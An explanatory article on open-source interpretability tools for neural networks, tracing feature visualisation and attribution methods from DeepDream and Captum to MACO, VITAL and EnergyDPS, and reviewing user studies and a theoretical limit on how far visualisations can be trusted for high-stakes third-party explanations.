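# Open-source interpretability tools and third-party explanations of neural networks: uses and limits

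## What the tools are and who uses them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its millions or billions of internal numbers, and reading them directly gives almost no idea why the network produced a given answer. Interpretability tools are programs that help people work out what happens between input and output. Technology companies and academic groups publish many of these tools for free, and outside developers use them to explain networks they did not build, including networks whose output helps decide a loan or a diagnosis.

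### Inside one image classifier

Much of the early work used GoogLeNet, an image classifier that some papers call InceptionV1. It scores a photograph for each of 1,000 classes, including "Labrador retriever" and "beagle". Engineers train such a network by showing it millions of examples and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that govern its arithmetic, until it gives the classifications they want (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, *Inceptionism*, 2015).

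The network does this arithmetic in stages, called layers. Image networks of that period typically had 10 to 30. The input layer takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel, each later layer computes new numbers from those of earlier layers, and the output layer produces the class scores. Early layers respond mostly to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to complex things such as whole buildings.

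The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes each one as a cube of numbers. Two dimensions of the cube correspond to positions in the image and the third to the layer's detectors, since the network applies the same detectors at every position. A neuron is one detector at one position, a channel is one detector across all positions, and "unit" can mean either. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. For example, several channels in GoogLeNet have high activations where a photograph shows a floppy ear.

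The network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It matters whether an explanation refers to a logit or a probability, because the probability of a class also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose a network had only two classes and gave "Labrador" a logit of 3 and "beagle" a logit of 2. The probability of "Labrador" would be 73%. If the beagle logit fell to 0, that probability would rise to 95%, although the evidence for a Labrador had not changed. For this reason, the library for language models described in *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) makes logits the default target of an explanation.

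The gradient is the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. If raising the floppy-ear activation by 0.01 raises the Labrador logit by 0.005, the gradient is 0.5. Many tools rely on gradients because software can compute the gradient of one output with respect to every pixel and every unit in a single backward pass through the network. But a gradient only describes small changes, so doubling an activation may not double its effect.

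### What a unit responds to, and what drove an output

Feature visualisation gives people an idea of what a unit in a network generally responds to. The software usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image strongly activates the chosen unit. Attribution scores how much each pixel, word or internal unit contributed to one particular output. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) drew this distinction when the vocabulary was still unsettled and some papers used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

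An example from *Inceptionism* shows why it helps to keep the questions separate. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of what one network classed as dumbbells, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is a useful warning about the class as a whole, but it does not establish that an arm raised the dumbbell score in any given photograph, which would require attribution on that photograph. A heat map of important pixels, however, might highlight the area around the arm without showing whether the network was responding to skin, a curved outline or the metal beside it.

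*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined a visualisation of each unit with an estimate of the unit's contribution to a class score, calculated as its activation multiplied by the gradient. In an announcement of the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explain that without the visualisations, a researcher would get something like "neuron 538 fired a little bit". With them, a user can see that a floppy-ear detector fired and that this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

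A statement of that kind depends heavily on the label, and some units are hard to label. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. If such a neuron gets a high attribution score for a photograph, the score alone does not show which of its meanings mattered. One hypothesis about why these neurons exist is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading features over shared neurons. If that is right, single neurons are often the wrong thing to label, and in much of the later work on language models, researchers look for better units to label.

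All of these are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for a finished model. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook, contrasts this approach with designing models to be interpretable from the start. It also distinguishes local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe behaviour across a dataset. Because the procedure is separate from the model, its explanation can differ from what the model computed. Faithfulness is how closely the two match, regardless of how convincing the explanation looks.

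The people who build the tools have been fairly open about this problem. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) warn in *Captum* that visual explanations can mislead, and their library includes a check that alters the input and compares the actual change in output with the change the attribution scores predict. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends by asking whether units keep a consistent meaning across images and whether any existing attribution method deserves trust, given recent evidence that many were unreliable. The article is still fairly optimistic, and considers attribution between neighbouring layers well founded because the mapping there is close to linear. For layers further apart, it cites the writers' own experience that scores for high-level features were more consistent than scores for pixels, which is weaker support than a measurement.

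### Open code, open weights and third parties

To inspect a model's activations or gradients, an outsider needs open code, meaning a tool anyone can download and run, and open weights, meaning learned parameters anyone can download. Without the weights, an outsider can only use black-box methods, which vary the input and record how the output changes.

Anthropic publishes interpretability code but keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents a library that draws attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal features that led a language model to one output. The library runs on open-weights models, and the examples use Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns activations into readable text, and reports findings from it about Claude Opus 4.6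 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also released the training code and trained versions for several open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in a newsletter also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer public access to two of these versions, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Outside researchers can therefore test the method on Gemma or Llama, but cannot repeat Anthropic's findings about Claude.

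Access can also fall in between. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic model may hold a copy of its non-public parameters, or it may only be able to send in scans and receive scores.

A third party here is a person or organization that explains or audits a model it did not train. Researchers are the most visible group. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools for language models, lists work by David Chanin on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, and by Andy Arditi on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Both researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a model's activations as a few features from a large dictionary.

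Researchers can pick a model with open weights and a tool that supports it, but other third parties have less choice about what they study. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model has to answer its customers' questions about a system that somebody else built. An auditor may examine that system for the bank or for a public authority, and a regulator may need to know whether its use complies with the law. The bank's auditor has to explain the model the bank uses, with whatever access the contract or the law provides.

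### From DeepDream to the language-model tools

The visualisation tools began at Google. In *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code behind the *Inceptionism* images on 1 July 2015, two weeks after the images appeared. Users could supply a photograph, choose which layers to enhance and plug in other pre-trained networks. DeepDream became best known for psychedelic art, but the research behind it continued, and in March 2018 the Google team released Lucid, a feature visualisation library with notebooks that users could run with one click. Lucid worked with TensorFlow, Google's software framework for neural networks, and other developers later wrote a version called Lucent for the rival framework PyTorch. Lucid is now dormant. The open-source catalogue ecosyste.ms lists it as archived, with the last change in February 2023.

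Attribution software developed separately. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016, and Lundberg and Lee published SHAP in 2017. SHAP is named after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each member of a coalition a share based on its contribution (*eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images*, 2023). In October 2019, Facebook AI released Captum, a PyTorch library that collects many such methods. It handles text, images, audio and video, and can score how much the inputs contribute to an output or a single hidden neuron, or how much a hidden layer contributes to an output.

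More specialised packages followed. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) introduced Zennit, which makes rule-based attribution methods easier to apply, and two companion programs that analyse the results across a whole dataset. Researchers had already used the three on millions of images to look for "Clever Hans" behaviour, where a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. *TorchEsegeta* (2021) combined seven existing packages, including Captum, SHAP, LIME and Lucent, and extended their techniques to segmentation models, which mark out regions of an image. By then, outsiders could use ready-made tools for both visualisation and attribution.

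Since 2025 most of the new releases have concerned language models. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of that site's code on 31 March 2025, and Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library in May. In December, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which includes sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Making these tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, far more than most third parties could manage, so outsiders who want tools on this scale depend on what the large companies release.

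Releases became more frequent in 2026. Natural language autoencoders came out in May. In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's current activations make it more likely to produce later. Lin then released interp-engine, the software that runs Neuronpedia's own tools, after checking its outputs on more than 50 models (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). The most recent entry in Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, is dated 15 October 2026 and covers an improved Jacobian lens.

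| Tool | Maker | Year | Models | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDream | Mordvintsev and colleagues, Google | 2015 | Image networks | Images that amplify what a layer responds to |
| LIME | Ribeiro and colleagues | 2016 | Any | Attribution, from altered inputs |
| SHAP | Lundberg and Lee | 2017 | Any | Attribution, from Shapley values |
| Lucid | Google | 2018 | Image networks (TensorFlow) | Feature visualisations |
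| Captum | Kokhlikyan and colleagues, Facebook AI | 2019 | Any PyTorch network | Attribution to inputs, layers and neurons |
| Zennit | Academic researchers | 2021 | PyTorch networks | Rule-based attribution |
| Circuit-tracing library | Anthropic Fellows, with Decode Research | 2025 | Open-weights language models | Attribution graphs |
| Interpreto | Poché and colleagues | 2025 | Language models in HuggingFace format | Attribution and learned concepts |
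| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Gemma 3 | Features inside each layer |
| Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | 2026 | Several open-weights language models | Text descriptions of activations |
| interp-engine | Lin, Neuronpedia | 2026 | More than 50 language models | Fast access to activations, for other tools to use |

### High-stakes decisions and the single case

A decision is high-stakes when a wrong outcome can seriously damage someone's health, safety, liberty or livelihood, and that person has little power to undo it. Deciding whether to grant a mortgage or whether a scan shows a tumour is high-stakes, unlike choosing which film to recommend. Kokhlikyan and colleagues name healthcare, finance and self-driving vehicles as areas where explaining a model is particularly important.

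Developers can often work with explanations that are right on average. Poché and colleagues give the example of a practitioner debugging a model that classifies the emotion in a text. The words that the tool highlights look plausible, yet several predictions are wrong. A global view then suggests that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and the practitioner discovers that the data sources had numbered the classes inconsistently. One or two unfaithful explanations would probably not have kept the practitioner from finding the problem. Anthropic's researchers take a similar approach to their natural language autoencoders. Because the explanations can be wrong, the researchers look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by independent methods.

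A refused loan applicant has only one explanation to go on, as does a doctor with one patient's scan. If a lender's attribution tool correctly identified the main reason for 95% of refusals, 500 out of 10,000 refused applicants would receive a wrong reason and could not tell from the letter that it was wrong. An applicant who was refused because of an error in their credit file, but was told the reason was existing debt, might pay off the debt and leave the error in place.

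Errors in individual explanations can cancel out completely in an average over many people. Suppose low income lowered two applicants' credit scores by two points each. If the tool reports a loss of four points for one applicant and none for the other, its average is correct, but both explanations are wrong.

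## How feature visualisation produces an image

The basic technique behind feature visualisation is activation maximisation, which dates from 2009. Much of the later research has been on how to make its images readable.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Activation maximisation reverses training: the network's parameters stay fixed and the software adjusts the image. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the goal as

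x* = argmax f(x)

where x is an image, f(x) is the chosen unit's activation for it, and x* is the image with the highest activation. No formula gives x* directly, so the software works towards it in small steps:

1. Choose a unit, such as channel 476 in the GoogLeNet layer "mixed4a".
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network to get f(x).
4. Run a backward pass to get the gradient ∂f/∂x, which holds one number for each colour value of each pixel.
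5. Move every colour value along its gradient: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x.
6. Return to step 3, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The step size η controls how much each update changes the image. With η at 0.05, a red value of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 rises to 0.60, and the same value with a gradient of −1 falls to 0.45. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the update 1,000 times. At best this reaches a local peak, where no small change would raise the activation further, although a different image might still produce a higher activation.

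The user also chooses what f measures. It can be the activation of a neuron, a channel or, as in DeepDream, a whole layer. It can also be the score of a class, for which *Feature Visualization* favours the logit over the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely. Logits gave better images in practice, but the article leaves open whether this is the reason or whether the softmax is hard to optimise through.

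### Why the plain version produces noise

Running these steps exactly as written produces an image full of fine, meaningless speckle that the unit responds to strongly. Part of the cause is the layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. In the backward pass, these layers give some pixels larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern that builds up over hundreds of updates. *Feature Visualization* does not treat this as a full explanation.

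The speckle is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and hardly any of the possible combinations look like a photograph. Training uses only photographs, so nothing prevents a unit from responding even more strongly to an image no camera would produce.

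### The remedies of 2017

One way *Feature Visualization* reduces the speckle is to shift, rescale and rotate the image by small random amounts before each update. If the speckle is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel swaps the light and dark squares, so updates computed at different shifts tend to cancel out. A larger shape, such as an ear, barely changes under the same shift, so its updates accumulate. For most of the article's images, the software ran 2,560 steps. At each step, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

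The Lucid tutorial shows how much transformations reduce the activation. After 512 steps without transformations, the objective for channel 476 was 2,420. It was 1,853 with shifts of up to two pixels and 1,196 with a full set of transformations. These are single runs, but they suggest that the readable image's activation is far below the unit's true maximum.

A second remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural images, so that the goal becomes

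x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real edges, which are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels too. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, reduces the problem somewhat.

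The third remedy changes how the software stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to patterns that alternate with every pixel, and the Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The software therefore rescales the wave strengths so that all frequencies carry equal energy, then updates them instead of the pixels. This makes fine patterns build up more slowly. The software also removes the correlation between red, green and blue values, as measured on the training images. The article calls the result a decorrelated space.

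This is preconditioning, which changes the direction of steepest ascent but not which image would score highest. In the Lucid tutorial, 512 steps raised the objective for another channel to 809 on pixels and to 1,191 in the decorrelated Fourier basis. Here, unlike with the transformations, the better-looking image also had the higher activation. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes which peak it reaches.

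The article places these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation, which gives adversarial noise, to looking through the dataset for images that activate the unit. Learned priors are close to the dataset end. They restrict the search with a second network that generates realistic images. This gives the most photorealistic results, but a viewer cannot easily tell which details came from the network under study and which from the generator.

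A realistic image can still show only one of the things a unit responds to. To find others, the software generates several images at once and rewards them for differing. It first computes a Gram matrix for each image:

G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

Here aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y), and the sum runs over all positions. The matrix records which channels respond together, but not where. To calculate the diversity term, the software adds up the cosine similarities between the matrices of every pair of images and negates the total. It then maximises this term together with the activation.

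The diversity term changed the interpretation of at least one GoogLeNet unit. A single optimised image showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images included one with upward curves and some without eyes, which suggested that it detected fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this interpretation, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The diversity term also showed that the polysemantic neuron described earlier responds to cats, foxes and cars. However, the term can create meaningless differences, such as stray eyes, or blend kinds of object that a person would separate, such as footballs and golf balls.

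### Lucid and Lucent

Lucid split this procedure into parts that users could change independently: an objective, an image parameterisation (pixels or waves), a list of transformations and a function that runs the optimisation. Objectives support ordinary arithmetic, so adding the objectives for two channels produces an image that activates both. One Lucid notebook uses a diversity term with a weight of 100 to make four images of a ball-detecting channel. From version 0.3, the library's "model zoo" offered 27 vision models through the same commands.

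Its PyTorch port keeps this structure. After installing Lucent with `pip install torch-lucent`, a user with a suitable graphics card can get an image of channel 476 by typing:

```
from lucent.modelzoo import inceptionv1
from lucent.optvis import render

model = inceptionv1(pretrained=True).to("cuda").eval()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a:476")
```

The last line leaves most of the choices described above to Lucent's defaults, which include the decorrelated Fourier basis, rotations of up to 10 degrees and rescaling of up to 10%. Setting `fft=False` and `decorrelate=False` in the image parameterisation switches back to plain pixels, and `transforms=[]` removes the transformations. In the documentation's example of removing the transformations for channel 476, the first attempt fails, and a user may get only a grey image. Users can visualise their own PyTorch image network by replacing the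 model and the layer name.

### MACO: fixing the spectrum

The 2017 recipe works much less well on newer and deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied it to every class of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The resulting images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem, and adding more transformations did not solve it.

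MACO represents an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). People recognise objects mainly from the phase. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases, so high-frequency noise cannot accumulate. This halves the number of values to optimise, and the method needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise. MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the run to make a transparency mask, which hides the areas that hardly mattered.

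Fel and colleagues made 500 class images for each of three networks and passed them to six other classifiers. Depending on the pairing, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of those from the 2017 method. MACO's gain on FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, was small. For the vision transformer, MACO scored 242 and the 2017 method 258, where lower is better.

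They also tested whether the images help people predict what activates a unit. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which would activate the unit more. Among the 174 people in the analysis, the odds of a correct answer were about 2 times as high with masked MACO images as with no images, and 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. Images from the 2017 method did not significantly improve the odds compared with no images. All the units represented whole classes, such as broccoli or peacock, so the result may not extend to units in the middle of a network.

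MACO is available in Xplique, a library from the same research project. Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* shows how to call it on a logit and recommends removing the softmax first.

### VITAL: matching real activations

MACO gives an image a natural mix of frequencies, but the image can still repeat the same eye or feather everywhere. To address this, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) drops maximisation and instead optimises the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of 50 real images. For a class, the real images are random photographs of that class, and for an inner unit they are the image patches that activate it most.

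A stripe detector might have activations of 6, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in a photograph of a distant zebra, and 9, 8, 7 and 7 in a generated image covered in stripes. VITAL sorts both lists, pairs the values by rank and penalises the squared differences. The penalty is smallest when the generated image has stripes in one place and few elsewhere, wherever that place is.

Matching alone would also copy things that merely occur alongside the feature, such as the grass behind a bird whose beak activates the unit. So for inner units, VITAL multiplies each activation by an attribution score that measures its relevance to the unit.

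Görgün and colleagues ran the class images through CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, and measured how often its top match was the intended class. The "Fourier" row shows results for the 2017 method, and DeepInversion is an earlier technique that also uses statistics of real activations.

| Images | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet121 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
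| Real photographs | 69% | 66% | 71% | 65% | 66% |
| VITAL | 67% | 64% | 59% | 68% | 56% |
| DeepInversion | 30% | – | 10% | – | – |
| MACO | 13% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| Fourier | 7% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

These differences are large, but the test is somewhat biased towards VITAL. Images score higher when they resemble real photographs of the class, and VITAL builds its images from the statistics of such photographs.

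The test on inner units is more informative because it measures the unit's own response. For 90 units in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the generated images with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. A score of 0.5 means that both sets activated the unit about equally. VITAL scored 0.56, the 2017 method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. So images made to maximise a unit's activation usually activated it less than the best real images did, probably because the constraints that make them readable also limit the activation.

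Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's images higher and described them in words closer to the true class. But images of a Persian cat and a husky had unrealistic anatomy, and for one vision transformer the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show the animal.

### Sampling from a distribution of images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to searching for a single best image. The image at the peak can be a freak that resembles almost nothing the unit responds to in practice. They propose to draw many images from a distribution that favours high activation but stays close to natural images:

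q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation it produces, and β sets how much the activation counts. When β is 1, an image is about 7.4 times as likely as an equally common one whose activation is 2 points lower. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of natural images.

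Nobody can compute p(x) exactly, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. At each step, EnergyDPS also moves the image along the gradient of the activation. Only an ideal version of this process is guaranteed to produce the right distribution, and EnergyDPS approximates that version.

Zhou and colleagues used a variant of the sparse autoencoder to find 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and tested EnergyDPS on them. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one), without knowing which method had made them. The human average was about 2.9 for EnergyDPS and about 2 for the method labelled MACO, but the raters differed a lot. One gave the two methods 3.57 and 1.02, while another gave them 2.90 and 2.77. The appendix describes the MACO baseline as direct optimisation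 of pixels, whereas the original MACO optimises only phases, so the comparison does not show that EnergyDPS beats the original.

The scores also depended on the type of unit. When GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images, 74% of the sparse features scored above 2.5, compared with 28% of single neurons.

EnergyDPS brings back the drawback of learned priors, because some of what a viewer sees comes from the diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, an automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural evidence that the network does use, and Fel and colleagues make a similar point about MACO. If an auditor examined a diagnostic network that relied on a faint high-frequency pattern left by one make of scanner, a method restricted to natural-looking images might hide that pattern.

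### Optimised images or real ones

The simpler alternative is to run a dataset through the network and show the images that activate the unit most. These images are always realistic, and even without a diversity term they often show several of the things the unit responds to. A user can also look at images that activate the unit moderately, which ordinary optimisation does not provide.

*Feature Visualization* argues for optimisation mainly on the grounds that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If every photograph that activates a unit shows a dog on grass, the photographs alone cannot establish whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. An optimised image contains only what raised the activation, at least when the constraints are weak. VITAL and EnergyDPS lose some of this advantage because both draw on what real images usually contain.

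Showing only the top few images can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest images contain a tennis ball. The images they generated for lower activations mostly show green surfaces and painted lines, as on a tennis court. Someone who saw only the top four photographs would probably call the feature a ball detector.

They report that searching ImageNet for one feature took 4,252 seconds, while generating an image with EnergyDPS took 96 seconds. This comparison somewhat understates the efficiency of searching, because a single pass through the dataset can record the activations of every unit at once. Searching could well be faster overall for a network with thousands of units.

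Many researchers show both kinds of image side by side. Fel and colleagues recommend this, and acknowledge earlier research in which real examples helped people more than optimised images did. For a third party, the choice may depend on what data is available. The 2017 method needs the network's weights and almost nothing else. MACO also needs the average spectrum of suitable images, VITAL needs about 50 reference images per unit, and EnergyDPS needs a diffusion model trained on similar material. An auditor who has a hospital's diagnostic network but none of its scans could run the 2017 method, but would have to find comparable scans elsewhere before using the others.

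## How far feature visualisations can be trusted

If a unit's feature visualisation shows fur, people will expect photographs of furry animals to activate the unit and photographs of cars not to. A clear image can still create the wrong expectation, so around 2020 researchers began to test whether visualisations help people predict how a unit will respond.

### Predicting a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a particular channel. To help them decide, participants saw reference images, which were synthetic images from the 2017 method in some trials and real photographs that strongly activated the same channel in others.

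With synthetic references, participants chose correctly in 82% of trials (± 4 points), compared with 50% for guessing, so the images do carry information. But participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. The advantage held in most layers, for experts and lay people, and for channels picked by hand or at random. With only one reference image, accuracy on the synthetic images fell to 65% (± 5 points), again below the result for photographs.

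This was a fairly easy version of the task. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that one photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Most photographs produce activations somewhere in between, and a user who wants to know how a unit responds to a particular scan has no such contrast to help them.

A second experiment tested the claim that optimised images isolate what causes a unit to activate. If they do, someone who has seen them should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, is covered. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tried this with a large online crowd and with experts. People who saw no visualisations were right in 60% of trials (± 3 points), perhaps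 because covering the main object usually affects the activation more than covering the background. People who saw optimised images were right in 68% (± 4 points), and simpler kinds of visualisation helped about as much.

Much of the critical evidence comes from one group of collaborators, since Zimmermann, Geirhos and Wieland Brendel co-wrote the papers on both experiments and *Don't trust your eyes*. However, the separate group that developed MACO later got a similar result for images from the 2017 method.

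MACO's images improved people's predictions, so the results from 2020 and 2021 should not count against every newer method. The user studies of VITAL in 2025 and EnergyDPS in 2026 measured how clear the images are, so they do not show whether the images improve predictions. Someone may see at once that an image shows stripes without knowing whether the unit would also respond to a fence.

### How the network processes a visualisation

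One possible reason people do worse with synthetic images is that the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for this and applied it to GoogLeNet.

The check uses the units in the final layer, because each of them stands for one known class. A good visualisation of "cat" should contain paws and other things that cat photographs contain, so it should activate many of the same units on its way through the network. For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues calculated how similar the activations were for:

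- two photographs of the same class, which shows how much similarity a good visualisation could reach;
- two photographs of different classes, which shows how much similarity to expect from unrelated images;
- a visualisation of a class and a photograph of that class.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations. If one image gives four units activations of 9, 4, 2 and 0, and another gives them 90, 6, 5 and 1, the correlation is 1 because both images put the units in the same order.

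They then rescaled the results so that a score of 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. Suppose that in one layer the average correlation is 0.50 within a class and 0.30 between classes. A visualisation with a correlation of 0.32 would score (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

In about the first two thirds of the layers, the real scores were close to 0. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to images optimised for "cat" than to photographs of flowers or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

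The low scores continue from the earliest layers into the middle of the network, where *Feature Visualization* found units that respond to parts of objects. A difference in the earliest layers alone would be harmless, since a visualisation can have unusual edges and colours and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

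Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image might fail such a check by repeating the photograph comparisons on two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, on which standard networks are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate, and NINCO has photographs of things that belong to none of the network's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more alike than visualisations and ordinary photographs were, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain the result only if visualisations are even less familiar to the network than NINCO's photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues do not rule out.

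Part of the gap may also reflect layout rather than content. Each comparison covers every channel at every position (802,816 numbers in the largest layer), so two images with the same features in different places would have a lower correlation. A photograph usually shows one cat in one place, while an optimised image often repeats eyes and fur all over. Photographs of the same class also differ from each other in layout, but probably less than they differ from optimised images.

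The conclusion is also broad for the amount of evidence. The check covered one network, one visualisation method and ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations of each. The researchers compared only a sample of the images, because comparing every pair of photographs in the standard test set would have taken about 1,800 years. Two other similarity measures gave the same result, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the rank correlation. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks could give different results. VITAL, which matches the activations of real images in several layers, should in principle do better than the 2017 method.

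A method could also pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation showed a realistic cow standing on grass. The method would pass the check because the image would activate the same units as real photographs of cows, but most viewers would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

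### What the highest activation leaves out

Better software might make visualisations that the network processes like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that would remain even if the optimisation worked perfectly.

A unit can be treated as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation. A perfect visualisation would show the images with the lowest and highest activations and give both activation values. The theorem concerns how well anyone can predict f for a new image from this information.

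Two simple functions show the difficulty. Let x be a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of an image that fur covers, and compare

f(x) = x^0.01

g(x) = x^100

Both functions increase steadily from 0 when x is 0 to 1 when x is 1. A perfect visualisation of either would therefore show no fur at the minimum and only fur at the maximum. Between these points, the functions differ greatly. When fur covers half the image, f is 0.993 and g is almost 0. Even when fur covers 90%, g is only about 0.00003.

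Someone who knows only the end points cannot tell whether f or g is the true function. For an image that is half fur, the safest guess is about 0.5, because moving it towards one function's value increases the error if the other function is true. Even that guess is wrong by almost 0.5 in either case. A unit computing f would respond to a cat's tail in the corner of a photograph, while a unit computing g would respond only to a close-up of a coat. The label "fur detector" fits both units, but it is little help in predicting which photographs activate them.

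The proof uses a slightly different pair made of straight lines. One function stays at its lowest value until the halfway point and then climbs, and the other reaches its highest value at the halfway point and stays there. At that point the two differ by the full range, so any prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. The general result is that for every prediction rule and every unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is somewhere wrong by at least

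(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

A user could match this without looking at either image, by always predicting the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations.

Extra knowledge about the unit could rule out some of the alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues worked out how much would be enough. They also considered an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or lowest value.

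| What the user knows about the function | Can the user reliably predict its value, exactly or approximately? | Can the user reliably tell whether it is closer to the highest or lowest value? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
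| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The third row from the bottom is perhaps the most surprising, since straight-line functions are so simple. Suppose a unit's activation depends on two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1. The visualisation shows that the activation is lowest, at 0, when a is 0 and b is 1, and highest, at 1, when a is 1 and b is 0. The activation might equal either a or 1 − b, but when both inputs are 1, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0. The visualisation therefore cannot show whether the unit responds to the presence of a or the absence of b.

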